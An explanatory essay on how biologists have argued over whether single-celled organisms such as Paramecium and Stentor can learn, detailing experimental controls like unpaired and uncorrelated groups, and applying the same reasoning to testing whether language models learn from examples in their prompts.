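# What disputes over learning in single cells teach about testing AI capabilities

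## The dispute over learning in single cells and what would settle it

Since about 1900, biologists have disagreed over whether a single-celled organism can learn. The dispute has centred on protists, which are single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and above all on *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, neither of which has neurons. Biologists agree that some experiences change how these cells behave, but they disagree about why. A cell that ignores a signal in the morning and reacts to it in the afternoon may have learned something about the signal, but it may also be hungrier, older, more irritable or in dirtier water. People who test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a similar difficulty because a model's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test.

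Both organisms are ciliates, which swim and feed by beating large numbers of hair-like cilia. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* (Brette, 2021) describes *Paramecium* as a cell 100 to 300 micrometres long that swims through fresh water at about a millimetre a second and eats bacteria and algae. When it hits an obstacle or an unpleasant chemical, an electrical pulse much like a neuron's makes it back up, turn and set off in a new direction. Biologists call this the avoiding reaction. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to a surface and filters food from the water. The species that most laboratories now use is about a millimetre long. *Stentor* contracts into a ball when disturbed and cannot feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring harmless bumps.

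Two ciliates are a tiny sample of the protists, which account for the vast majority of the diversity among organisms whose cells have nuclei (Larson, 2023, *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*). We can't infer from *Paramecium* what other protists can do.

### A short chronology

In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described irritating *Stentor roeseli* repeatedly in the same way. The cell bent away, then changed the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. The physiologist Jacques Loeb championed a view, influential at the time, that such organisms had only tropisms, which are unlearned reactions to forces such as light and gravity. If so, the same stimulus should keep producing the same reaction. It didn't, so Jennings inferred that something inside the cell had changed.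 He took pains to rule out fatigue, according to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021). He also suspected that protists could connect one stimulus with another, as Pavlov's dogs did, but he had little evidence.

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber claimed to have that evidence. From 1952 she reported that *Paramecium* would cling to a clean wire after repeated meetings with a wire coated in bacteria, its food. In 1957 Donald Jensen, another psychologist, answered that the bacteria had changed the fluid and that the cells had learned nothing. He also objected that Gelber's concepts came from work on higher animals, and that using them here "overestimates the sensory and motor capabilities of this organism". Jensen's view prevailed for half a century. The magazine The Scientist reported that a search of academic papers from 1980 to 2020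 found hardly any mention of Gelber. A failed replication that used the wrong species of *Stentor* also discredited Jennings's results among specialists, until a Harvard laboratory repeated the work with the right species in 2019.

In 1979, when few researchers were studying learning in single cells, Hennessey and colleagues trained *Paramecium* to give the avoiding reaction to a tone by pairing the tone with an electric shock. Their experiment matters a good deal to the dispute now.

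Gershman and colleagues reopened the dispute in 2021, concluding that Gelber's experiments had convincingly demonstrated conditioning despite their limitations. Brette, who reviewed much of the same literature that year, disagreed. He thought it plausible that feeding had simply made Gelber's cells less active and more likely to stick to things, and he counted the tone experiment as the one documented case of learning in *Paramecium*.

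Most of the newer results come from *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of Jennings's species. In 2023 biologists followed single cells under automated tapping and found that each one stops responding abruptly, even though the average response over many cells falls smoothly. In 2026 *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* measured how cells stop responding, recover and then relearn. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) explored the chemistry behind the change. UCSF's announcement of that work, *No Brain Required* (2026), likened this chemistry to the machinery in human neurons. A preprint from Gershman's group, described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, reported that cells came to contract at a weak tap when a strong one regularly followed it.

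Biologists now widely accept that single cells can learn to ignore a repeated harmless stimulus. They do not agree that a single cell can learn that one event goes with another. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025), a review that covers both physical systems and living ones, describes the question of conditioned reflexes in single cells as "debated to this day". Gershman himself, who had found Gelber convincing in 2021, told Refractor that the evidence from organisms other than *Stentor* was controversial. (One can hold both views. A convincing experiment can stay controversial for a long time.)

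Some of the opposition rests on what is already known about the cell rather than on any particular experiment. Judith Van Houten, a *Paramecium* biologist at the University of Vermont, wrote to Gershman's group that Gelber's experiments were flawed and that claims of associative learning are incompatible with what is known about *Paramecium*. The Scientist quotes her as insisting that behavioural studies start from the established physiology. That is reasonable, and a surprising claim does need more support than an expected one. But physiologists have not worked out everything the cell can do, and a similar argument from Jensen in 1957 contributed to the neglect of Gelber's results before anyone had settled whether they were right. On McGivernLab's *Events* page, the organisers of a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh still listed as unresolved whether experimental methods designed around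 animals carry over straightforwardly to microorganisms.

### Four kinds of change that look alike

Much of the argument depends on four terms from animal psychology. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* divides learning into non-associative learning, in which the response to a single type of event changes, and associative learning, which links two or more events.

Habituation is a form of non-associative learning in which the response to a repeated harmless stimulus undergoes a lasting decline specific to that stimulus. A *Stentor* that contracts at the first taps on its dish and ignores later ones has habituated if a harder tap still makes it contract.

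In sensitization, by contrast, strong stimulation makes an organism more responsive in general. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function* gives the example of the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when touched and does so more strongly after a single electric shock to the tail. The slug need not connect the shock with the touch, since after the shock it might react more strongly to almost any stimulus.

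In Pavlovian conditioning, a dog repeatedly hears a bell and then gets food, until it salivates at the bell alone. The bell is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a signal that meant nothing to the dog at first. The food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), which matters to the dog without training. Associative learning is any change in behaviour that depends on the relation between two events, so a dog that heard as many bells and ate as much food, but with no relation between them, should not salivate at the bell.

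Pseudo-conditioning can look exactly like this. If a dog receives a series of shocks without ever hearing a bell, it may still flinch when someone later rings one. In such cases, exposure to the US alone produces the response, usually by sensitizing the animal. If the experimenter had rung the bell before each shock, the dog would still have flinched at the bell, and the experimenter would have wrongly credited the pairing. The same problem could affect the 2026 tapping experiment, since a series of strong taps might make a *Stentor* more sensitive to weak ones whatever order the two came in.

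### What counts as learning

Part of the disagreement is over what "learning" means. Gershman and colleagues begin with a broad definition, on which learning is any persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. This definition assumes nothing about mechanism, so it doesn't rule out cells in advance. But they consider it too broad, because it includes processes such as maturation and changes of motivation. Fatigue and sensory adaptation can also fit it.

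Repeated tapping can exhaust a *Stentor* until it can no longer contract. Nobody would want to call this learning, even though experience caused the change in behaviour, the change lasts for a while, and it may help the cell by saving its remaining energy.

Maturation is harder to rule out in protists than in dogs. According to Brette, a well-fed *Paramecium* can divide every six hours, so the cells at the end of a day-long experiment may be four divisions removed from those at the start. Starvation triggers sexual reproduction. Cells fed during training may therefore be at a different stage of life from unfed cells, and behave differently for that reason. Gelber knew about this problem, so she counted divisions and limited the bacteria she supplied, to avoid the nucleus reorganising during an experiment.

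Sensory adaptation is the hardest case to classify. When *Paramecium* moves into warmer water, its avoiding reactions become more frequent, but over a couple of hours its behaviour returns to normal and it comes to prefer the new temperature. The change is persistent, adaptive and caused by experience, so it counts as learning under the broad definition. Brette classifies it as adaptation rather than learning.

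The same process can also look like conditioning. Armus and colleagues gave *Paramecium*, which normally avoids bright light, electrical stimulation whenever it entered the lighted half of a small bath. Afterwards the cells spent more time in the light. Gershman and colleagues think the cells learned to associate the light with the stimulation, which attracts them. Brette argues that the cells just got used to the light, because current drives *Paramecium* towards the negative electrode, which was in the lighted half, and so kept them there for a long time. When the experimenters stimulated cells in the half with the positive electrode, the cells later spent less time there. The effect also required light during training, and it did not last. Brette's account explains all of these results, so it is the better one for now.

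Narrower definitions deal with these cases by specifying what must happen inside the learner. Empiricist philosophers and, later, behaviourist psychologists defined learning as the formation of associations. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network, define it as changes in connections, and neuroscientists as changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. All these definitions exclude fatigue. Strictly speaking, the associative definition also excludes habituation, which requires only one stimulus. The neuroscientists' definition is even less useful in this dispute, because a single cell has no synapses and so could never count as learning, whatever it did in an experiment.

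Another tradition defines learning as extracting information from experience and storing it in a memory that can guide later behaviour. This definition leaves open what the memory consists of, and it plainly appeals to Gershman and colleagues, who are interested in the idea that molecules inside a cell might store the information. It is hard to apply in practice, because an experimenter sees behaviour and has to infer what the cell has stored. In favourable cases this can be done. For example, one could vary the time between a tone and a shock and see whether the timing of the cell's response shifts to match. But a simple rise or fall in responding shows very little about stored information.

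Brette's shorter definition is "a persistent stimulus-specific change in behavior". Its advantage is that an experimenter can check it by presenting a different stimulus. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of work on the slime mould *Physarum*, gives an example. *Physarum* is a giant single cell with many nuclei, and it avoids both quinine and caffeine. Researchers made it cross a bridge of quinine jelly to reach food, and over five days it lost much of its aversion to quinine. It still avoided caffeine, and moulds that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine. Exhaustion or dulled senses would have affected the response to both substances, so neither can explain the change. The tone experiment also meets the definition, because Hennessey's cells could learn to react specifically to a tone of 300 hertz or to one of 500 hertz.

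The slime mould satisfies Brette's definition although it has only habituated, so a change can be specific without being associative. The definition also doesn't sharply separate learning from adaptation, since one could argue that a new preferred temperature is specific to temperature. It still works better than the other definitions for sorting out the experiments, but any claim of associative learning must also show that the change depended on how the two events were related.

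Audrey Dussutour, whose group trained the slime moulds, told The Scientist that she would be just as happy to use the word "adaptation", and that people get upset because biologists call it learning. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks that a separate vocabulary for cells would hide real parallels with animals. Either may be right about the word, but changing it would not settle whether bacteria in the fluid drew Gelber's cells to the wire.

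### Two groups and two times

The basic design for settling such questions separates the experience from the test. The experimenter first gives two groups of cells different experiences, then later exposes both to the same stimulus under the same conditions. If the groups respond differently, their earlier experiences must have left a trace.

A little notation shows what this achieves. Let R(E, S, A) be the strength of a cell's response, where E is its earlier experience, S its present situation and A its age. An experimenter who trains one group and compares it before and after is comparing

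R(none, S₁, A₁) with R(training, S₂, A₂).

All three terms have changed, and any of them could account for a difference. With two groups the comparison at the later time is between

R(training, S₂, A₂) and R(other experience, S₂, A₂),

and only the experience differs. In the one-group version situation and age are confounds, which is to say factors that vary together with the one under test and could explain the result instead.

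This works only if the situations at the test are the same. Gelber's first experiment had the right design, because it tested both trained and untrained cells with a clean wire before and after training. Jensen objected, in effect, that the situations still differed because the trained cells sat in fluid with more bacteria. If he was right, the result was an artifact, produced by the procedure rather than by learning. The delay before the test also matters, because it gives short-lived effects, such as a burst of agitation after a shock, time to die away. The experimenter should assign cells to groups at random and test them once before training, in case the groups differed from the start.

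Even a perfect run of this design shows only that experience left some trace in the cells. If the comparison cells were left in their dish, the difference could come from the food, the shocks, the handling or anything else in the training. Showing that pairing matters requires a comparison group that receives the same stimuli unpaired.

A rival explanation is useful only if it predicts something that the favoured one does not. The peer reviews of *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* contain a good example. *Stentor* habituates faster to a second series of taps than to the first, an effect called potentiation. One reviewer, who had seen this effect in earlier work, had always been a little sceptical of it. The reviewer suggested that the cells might not have fully recovered from the first series and so began the second still partly habituated, which would look like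 faster learning even if they had not learned faster.

The researchers had already checked for this by plotting, for each series, how fast the cells were learning against how likely they were to respond at that moment. If incomplete recovery were the full explanation, a cell with a given probability of responding would learn at the same rate in both series, so the second curve would lie on top of the first and lack only its upper end, where responses are most likely. The curves did not overlap this way. The reviewer admitted to thinking of incomplete recovery, "yes, that is definitely what is happening," on first seeing the data, but called this result very strong.

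### Language models and their tests

A language model is a computer program that calculates, given some text, how likely each possible next piece (a word or part of a word) is to follow. It can produce an answer, an essay or a computer program by adding one piece at a time. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers adjust by training the model on enormous amounts of text. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, such as a question, sometimes preceded by instructions or a few solved examples. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to find out what a model can do.

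Researchers make two claims about AI models that resemble the claims about cells. One is that models can learn in context, meaning they improve at a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. The other is that models have evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell a test from real use. The evidence for both starts with a model responding differently when its prompt changes, and the tester has to work out what caused the different response.

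Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. A model with fixed weights has not learned if learning means a change in connections, but perhaps it has if learning means extracting information and using it later. If the change must persist, the answer depends largely on whether it must outlast the prompt, because the next conversation normally starts without the prompt's examples.

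A tester can use most of the two-time design on a model, in some ways more easily than a biologist can on a cell. The tester can run exact copies of the model thousands of times on two prompts that differ only in their earlier text and end with the same question, with no hunger or age to control for. But the earlier text is still part of the input when the model reaches the question, whereas an experimenter can remove the baited wire before testing a cell. Experience and present situation overlap, so the tester cannot hold S fixed while varying E. Jensen's worry about leftover bacteria therefore applies with some force to prompts, whose examples may contain the answer or give it away.

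The table lists explanations for "it responds differently now", with learning in the last two rows.

| Explanation | What it predicts for a cell | Matching explanation for a model's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The cell responds weakly to every stimulus, even a strong or new one, and rest restores the response | A very long prompt lowers the score on all kinds of question |
| Sensory adaptation | The cell gets used to a condition such as light or warmth after exposure alone, with no second event | The model copies the wording or the last answer in the prompt, whatever the question |
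| Maturation | Untrained cells of the same age and diet change just as much | The developer updated the model between the two tests |
| Hunger or another change of motivation | Feeding or starving the cell has the same effect without any training | The instructions ask for more care, or the tester allows more computing time |
| Sensitization or pseudo-conditioning | The strong stimulus has the same effect alone as it has in pairs | Examples with wrong answers help as much as correct ones, because both show the topic and format |
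| Artifact of the surroundings | Untrained cells respond in the same way in the trained cells' fluid | The prompt or the test files give away the answer |
| Difference from the start | The groups already differ in a test before training | The model met the test questions during its original training |
| Observer's expectations | The difference shrinks when the scorer does not know which group is which | The grader favours answers that fit the expected result |
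| Chance | The difference disappears in a larger repeat of the experiment | The score moves as much when the tester runs the same test again |
| Habituation | The cell ignores the repeated stimulus for some time and still responds to others | No close match |
| Associative learning | The response depends on how the two stimuli were related in training | The score depends on which answers go with which questions in the examples, and the gain extends to new questions |

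## Controls that separate learning from sensitization

If a *Paramecium* jerks backwards at a tone after a series of tones and shocks, it may have learned to associate the two, or the shocks may simply have sensitized it. Experimenters try to tell these explanations apart by giving other cells only part of the same treatment, and what they can conclude depends on which part they leave out.

In *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* (1967), the psychologist Robert Rescorla proposed that a control group should get everything the trained group gets except the contingency between the conditioned stimulus (CS) and the unconditioned stimulus (US), which is roughly how well the CS predicts the US. He reviewed the controls in common use and argued that none of them met this standard, alone or in combination. A flawed control can still be informative if one knows the direction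 of its bias.

### The tone alone and the shock alone

The simplest control is to play the tone to some cells as often as to the trained cells, but never shock them. If these cells respond to the tone just as much, the shocks did not cause the response. This accounts for any natural reaction to the tone and any change from getting used to it. It cannot rule out sensitization, because the control cells have had no shocks to sensitize them. Rescorla also objected that a subject may get used to a tone at a different rate in a place where shocks occur.

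Giving the shock alone tests directly for pseudo-conditioning. In *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting*, researchers trained some mice with a tone and a shock, then tested them with a sound that also contained a burst of noise. The mice darted when they heard the noise, although it had never been paired with a shock. To find out whether shocks alone could cause the darting, the researchers gave two more groups the same schedule of shocks in silence and compared them with mice that had received noise and shock together.

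The weakness of the shock-alone control is that its subjects first hear the tone at the test, whereas the trained group has heard it many times. An animal may startle at a new sound or stop responding to a familiar one, and either would produce a difference between the groups unrelated to pairing. Using both controls doesn't solve the problem, since tones and shocks may affect each other when a subject gets both. For instance, a shock might undo the habituation produced by the last few tones.

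### Both stimuli, kept apart

The next step is what psychologists call the explicitly unpaired control, in which the control cells get as many tones and as many shocks as the trained cells, but never a tone and a shock close together. Both groups are then equally familiar with the tone and equally exposed to the shock.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that an experimenter tests three groups of cells with a tone, and that 10% respond after hearing the tone alone, 45% after unpaired tones and shocks, and 60% after paired ones. Someone who had run only the tone-alone control would credit 50 percentage points to conditioning. But the unpaired cells have already gained 35 of those points without any pairing, so only 15 of the 50 depend on it. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up, which becomes doubtful as responses approach 100%.)

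Even the 15 points may overstate the effect of pairing. Rescorla objected that an unpaired schedule does more than remove the relation between tone and shock. If a shock never follows soon after a tone, the tone is a reliable sign that no shock is coming, and a subject could learn that the tone means safety. It would then respond less to the tone than if the two had been unrelated. "How can we know which group showed Pavlovian conditioning?" Rescorla asked. If unrelated tones and shocks had produced a response of 52% in the example, pairing would account for only 8 of the 15 points, and learned safety in the control group would account for the other 7.

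Some experimenters instead give each shock just before a tone. This has the same flaw, because a period without shocks still follows every tone.

### Contingency and the uncorrelated control

The contingency between two stimuli can be expressed as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(US given CS) − P(US given no CS).

Rescorla based the idea on these two probabilities but deliberately left open how to combine them. One simple way is to subtract the probability of shock without the tone from the probability with it. The difference is positive when the tone predicts shock, negative when it predicts safety, and zero when it predicts neither.

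Suppose a session is divided into 100 equal slices of time. In the table, the tone plays in 20 of them in every treatment except shock alone.

| Treatment | Shocks during the 20 tone slices | Shocks during the 80 other slices | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 20 | 0 | 20/20 − 0/80 = 1 |
| Explicitly unpaired | 0 | 20 | 0/20 − 20/80 = −0.25 |
| Uncorrelated | 4 | 16 | 4/20 − 16/80 = 0 |
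| Tone alone | 0 | 0 | 0/20 − 0/80 = 0 |
| Shock alone | No tones | 20 in the whole session | Undefined |
| Paired, with a shock in every other slice too | 20 | 80 | 20/20 − 80/80 = 0 |

In the uncorrelated control, which Rescorla called the truly random control, the subject gets as many tones and shocks as a trained subject does, but their timing is unrelated, so only a few coincide by chance. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the answers among the examples in its prompt. The tone-alone treatment also has a contingency of zero (last column), but it lacks the shocks, so zero contingency is not enough to make a good control.

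The last row contains as many pairings as the first, but the tone does not help predict a shock, because shocks are equally common without it. Gershman and colleagues point out that animals do not become conditioned under this schedule, and use this to reinterpret an experiment in which stirring the fluid abolished Gelber's effect. If they are right about the animals, counting pairings is the wrong way to measure how much a subject could have learned.

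An uncorrelated control should have the same spacing between shocks as the trained group. Keeping the tones at regular intervals and scattering the control group's shocks at random would make that spacing differ. Rescorla solved this by varying the intervals in the trained group as well. Two independent timers with the same settings can then deliver the control group's tones and shocks. The tone also must not predict a shock later in the session, even half an hour later.

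Many psychologists disliked this control because its chance pairings might condition the control subjects a little. Rescorla replied that the objection assumes that pairing produces conditioning, when the real cause may be contingency. He also said that it wouldn't matter if control subjects responded strongly to the tone, since the experimenter is interested in how much the trained group differs from them. *Pavlovian Conditioning and the Random Control Procedure*, a thesis from McMaster University, gives the objection some support. It reports that in pilot work this control made animals suppress their behaviour during the signal, as they would if they feared it.

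If chance pairings condition the control group, it responds more, which shrinks the measured effect of pairing. An unpaired group can instead learn that the first stimulus signals safety and respond less, which exaggerates the effect. Because the two controls tend to err in opposite directions, a result that holds against both is much more convincing than one that holds against only one.

### Two signals for the same cell

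In differential training, each subject receives two signals, only one of which is paired with the unconditioned stimulus (US). *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* calls the paired signal the CS+ and the other the CS−. General irritability should raise the response to both, so sensitization doesn't explain why a subject comes to respond only to the CS+. Each subject also serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter if some cells are more active than others.

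The experimenter has to swap the signals for half of the subjects, in case one tone is naturally more alarming than the other. Even then, Rescorla's objection to unpaired controls applies, because the CS− is an unpaired signal. The subject may have learned that the CS− means safety, that the CS+ means shock, or some of each. This ambiguity matters little when testing only whether a cell can learn a relation between two events, since learning that a signal means safety is also associative learning, but it matters more when trying to find out what the cell learned. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* recommends combining comparisons within subjects with comparisons between groups.

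### Tone and shock in Paramecium

In *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) used unpaired and uncorrelated controls as well as differential training, in six experiments with 155 cells. Their laboratory had previously studied tube escape, in which a *Paramecium* sucked into a thin tube gets out faster after a few trials. They could repeat the effect but could not easily identify the stimuli, which have to be known before they can be unpaired. The conditioning experiments used a tone and a shock, which were much easier to control.

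Each *Paramecium caudatum* was held alone in a centimetre-long glass tube with an electrode at each end. The tube sat on a loudspeaker, which played a tone that reached the cell as a vibration. The tone lasted four seconds, and in paired training a shock came on for the last two. The shock always triggered the avoiding reaction, while the tone rarely did in untrained cells. A backward jerk or spin counted as a conditioned response only if it came in the first two seconds of the tone, before the shock began.

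Each cell's score measured how much its responding increased during training. A cell that responded on every trial would score zero. A cell that ignored the first five tones and responded to the last five would get the highest possible score over ten trials, about 1.4. An unlearned reaction to the tone could not produce a high score by itself, but steadily growing irritability could.

In the first experiment, 40 cells had ten pairings each. The tone was 300 hertz for ten cells, 400 hertz for 20 and 500 hertz for ten. The average scores were 0.14, 0.28 and 0.49 respectively, and only the score at 300 hertz was too low to distinguish from chance. By the end, about 40% of the cells were responding. The experiment had no control group, so it could not separate conditioning from sensitization.

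The second experiment used 30 cells, a 350-hertz tone and longer gaps between trials. Ten cells received paired tones and shocks and scored 0.70 on average. Ten others received the same number of tones and shocks, but with each shock seven seconds after the tone had ended, and scored −0.11. These unpaired cells also did not begin to jerk in the two seconds just before each shock, when no tone was playing. Jerking then would have been a sign of sensitization.

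To check Rescorla's objection, Hennessey and colleagues gave the remaining ten cells unpaired training first and paired training afterwards. They reasoned that if the cells had learned that the tone meant safety, they should then fail to learn that it meant shock. The cells did learn, with an average score of 0.39. This is weaker evidence against learned safety than it looks, because learned safety might only slow later conditioning, and 0.39 is well below the 0.70 of the cells that had pairings from the start. Judging from the published statistics, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but ten cells are too few to rule out some learned safety.

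The third experiment properly addressed the objection. Fifteen cells received 14 pairings of a tone with a shock, at intervals that varied between 8 and 32 seconds. Another 15 received 14 tones and 14 shocks on independent random schedules. The experimenters discarded these control cells' responses to any tone that coincided with a shock, since the shock could have caused them. The trained cells responded to the tone substantially more often than the controls.

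After a 30-second pause, both groups received ten tones without shocks. This is the best comparison in the paper because both groups were now in the same situation, after the same number of tones and shocks. The trained cells still responded much more, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance even with only 15 cells in each group. With only 14 trials, a random schedule will seldom give any one cell a contingency of exactly zero, but the deviations should roughly cancel out across the group.

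Gershman and colleagues write that the uncorrelated control eliminated learning. The original paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that the trained cells' responses were "not wholly due to pseudoconditioning". Some sensitization may well have contributed to those responses, as in the invented example.

### Extinction, retention and the two tones

The other three experiments are less decisive. In one, ten cells learned to respond to the tone, stopped responding when it came ten times without shock (extinction), and started again when the shocks returned. The recovery shows that the cells had not stopped from exhaustion, and the full cycle shows that training had not changed them irreversibly. But the experiment does not separate learning from sensitization, because a cell made irritable by shocks should also calm down when the shocks stop. Rescorla made the same point in 1967 and recommended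 extinguishing a response with uncorrelated stimuli instead of removing the US.

To test retention, the experimenters trained ten cells, stored each in its own drop for 24 hours and trained them again. The cells responded more in the early trials of the second day than they had on the first. Storage alone might have made them more reactive, so the experimenters compared five more trained cells with five that were stored untrained for a day before their first pairings. The trained cells did better. Another five stored cells, given unpaired tones and shocks on the second day, did not become more responsive.

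Hennessey and colleagues found that some effect of the first day's treatment lasted 24 hours, a long time for a cell that can divide every few hours. They replaced the few cells that did divide. But the crucial comparison was between two groups of five cells, and no group received unpaired shocks on the first day. The effect could therefore have been an aftereffect of the shocks rather than a memory of the pairing. The second experiment makes this less likely, because unpaired shocks had no visible sensitizing effect there.

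The last experiment exposed 20 cells to tones of 300 and 500 hertz in turn, with ten trials of each. Half of the cells got the shock with the lower tone and half with the higher one. The average score was 0.36 for the tone that came with a shock and 0.01 for the other, and it made no difference which of the two tones was paired with the shock. The result only just reached statistical significance.

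It also has a flaw, which Hennessey and colleagues recognised. The tones alternated strictly, so a cell could have anticipated a shock on every other trial without telling the tones apart. They thought this unlikely because the unpaired cells in the second experiment had shown no sign of learning when they were safe from shock, but that evidence was weak. Playing the tones in random order would have settled the question. Cells in the second experiment were shocked every 20 seconds and learned well, which rules out the simpler explanation that cells were still too tired to respond 20 seconds after a shock.

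### Why a sceptic accepts the tone experiment

Brette thinks many studies of learning in *Paramecium* lack appropriate controls or observations, but he accepts this one because the trained response disappeared in extinction, lasted in storage and was specific to one tone or the other. This fits his definition of learning as a persistent, stimulus-specific change.

The explanations he prefers for other experiments also do little to explain these results. He suspects that eating made Gelber's cells sluggish or sticky, but nobody fed these cells. Armus's cells could drift towards the negative electrode, but Hennessey's shocks used alternating current, so neither electrode stayed negative. A sound leaves nothing behind in the water, and if the shocks altered the fluid, they should have altered it for the uncorrelated group as well.

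Brette does not mention the uncorrelated control, which is arguably a better reason to accept the study than the ones he gives. The evidence that cells could tell the tones apart is the weakest of the three, and the evidence for retention comes from very few cells. If both failed to replicate, the uncorrelated control would still be evidence that pairing matters. The other two results alone would not show this, because a lasting reaction to one particular tone might have arisen without pairing.

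Hennessey and colleagues concluded that "the burden of proof now lies with the contrary point of view". That seems a little strong for one paper from one laboratory, especially as someone had to judge by eye whether a cell had jerked. They did rescore the responses from videotape and found no significant disagreement. A critic now has to explain why two groups of cells that received the same tones and shocks behaved differently, and neither irritability nor fatigue explains the difference.

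### Weak and strong taps in Stentor

The 2026 preprint from Gershman's group makes a similar claim for *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor, the researchers let a few dozen cells settle in dishes for several hours and then tapped the dishes from below. With repeated taps, fewer and fewer cells contracted, which is ordinary habituation. In the pairing procedure, a weak tap came one second before a strong one, and the pair was repeated every 45 seconds. The weak tap by itself made only a modest share of cells contract. Over roughly the first ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, but this response then gradually faded although the pairs continued.

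The habituation result is a partial control. If repeated taps by themselves reduce contraction, repetition of the weak tap is unlikely to explain the initial rise, so the strong taps must have contributed. But it may not have mattered that they came just after the weak ones. Refractor mentions no cells that received strong taps alone, or weak and strong taps at unrelated times, so sensitization by the strong taps remains a possible explanation.

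The later fall in responses does not rule out sensitization. If sensitization only accumulated, responses would keep rising, but *Stentor* also habituates, and the two processes can run at once. If the cells became irritable quickly and got used to the taps more slowly, responses would rise and then fall, as they did. Conditioning also needs an extra explanation for the fall, because the strong tap kept following the weak one and an ordinary conditioned response would be expected to level off. Gershman takes the pattern as a sign that single cells can implement "non-trivial learning algorithms". He may be right, but the shape of the curve is poor evidence for choosing between conditioning and sensitization combined with habituation.

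An unpaired group would provide much better evidence. It would get the same weak and strong taps, but far apart in time. Sensitization predicts the same initial rise in responses to the weak tap in both groups, while conditioning predicts a larger rise in the paired group. The experiment would need longer gaps, because a *Stentor* takes about 45 seconds to extend again after contracting and cannot contract while it is still in a ball. For the same reason, giving the weak tap one second after the strong one would be uninformative. Adding a group with uncorrelated taps would control for the possibility that unpaired cells had learned to treat the weak tap as safe.

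If pairing does turn out to matter, the result might be alpha conditioning, because the weak tap was never neutral and some cells contracted at it from the start. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* uses this separate category for associations between two stimuli that both already produce a response. Alpha conditioning counts as associative learning, but it strengthens an existing reaction, whereas Hennessey's cells had hardly reacted to the tone before training.

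### Electric fields and amoebae

De la Fuente and colleagues claimed in 2019 to have conditioned *Amoeba proteus*, a single cell that crawls. A later study, *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, tracked more than 2,000 cells and reported conditioning in three species of amoeba, including *Amoeba proteus*. The conditioned stimulus was an electric field, and the unconditioned stimulus was a peptide, a small protein fragment of a kind that bacteria release and that attracts amoebae. The cells wandered in all directions without a stimulus but migrated to the negative electrode in the field.

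Such baseline tests are necessary because they show what each stimulus does before training, but they correspond to the tone-alone control and don't measure the effect of pairing. Testing two thousand amoebae makes a chance result very unlikely, but exposure to the peptide alone could still change all of them in the same way.

The design does have an advantage over taps and tones because the response has a direction. Suppose the peptide is at the positive electrode during training, and the cells later move toward that electrode when only the field is applied. General arousal might make an amoeba crawl faster to the negative electrode, but there is no obvious reason it would reverse the cell's direction. Sensitization is therefore a less plausible explanation here than for *Stentor*.

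Long exposure to the field or the peptide might also explain the result, because it could weaken or reverse the cell's normal reaction to the field even if the cell has not learned to associate the two. To rule this out, some amoebae would have to receive the field and the peptide for just as long but at unrelated times. Putting the peptide at the negative electrode for half of the trained cells would also help. If training only disrupts the normal reaction, these cells should turn towards the positive electrode as often as the rest, but if they have learned where the peptide was, they should keep going to the negative one.

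## Testing whether a language model learns from the examples in its prompt

A tester who wants a language model to sort film reviews can put a few sorted reviews in the prompt before the new one. Each example pairs an input (the review) with a label ("positive" or "negative"). Models usually do better with such examples than without them. But the improvement alone doesn't show that the model has learned how reviews relate to labels, just as a *Paramecium* that jerks at a tone after some shocks may not have connected the tone with the shocks.

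The examples might help just by showing the topic and the answer format. They might lead the model to perform a task it already learned in training, since its training text probably included many film reviews with verdicts attached. Or the model might infer a new rule from them. Only in this last case should the model's answers depend on which label goes with which review.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call recalling a known task "task recognition" and inferring a new mapping "task learning". Under pure recognition, the model would give the same answer if it received the inputs and the labels as two separate lists:

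P(answer | new input, examples) = P(answer | new input, list of inputs, list of labels).

This equation also holds if the examples help only with topic and format, so a test based on it can detect task learning but cannot tell the other two explanations apart.

### Taking the examples apart

The table lists the main controls, with film reviews as the illustration.

| Prompt | What comes before the new review | What can raise the score |
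|---|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing, or an instruction | Knowledge from training |
| Inputs only | Reviews without labels | The above, plus topic and style |
| Shuffled labels | Reviews with labels dealt out at random | The above, plus the set of labels and the format |
| Correct labels | Reviews with their own labels | The above, plus the pairing |
| Flipped labels | Good reviews marked "negative", bad ones "positive" | The pairing, if it overrides the usual meaning of the labels |
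| Meaningless labels | Good reviews marked "foo", bad ones "bar" | The pairing, plus knowledge of what makes a review good |
| New rule | Inputs sorted by a rule that the tester invented | The pairing, with little help from training |

Shuffling the labels serves the same purpose as Rescorla's uncorrelated control. It keeps the reviews, labels and format the same and removes only the relation between reviews and labels. Contingency here is the probability that a good review is labeled "positive" minus the probability that a bad review is. It is 1 for correct labels and averages 0 for shuffled ones. A single shuffled prompt will often have a nonzero contingency (with eight good and eight bad reviews, the standard deviation is about 0.26), so the tester should average over many shuffles. Flipped labels have a contingency of −1, so they are as informative as correct ones and unsuitable as an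 uncorrelated control.
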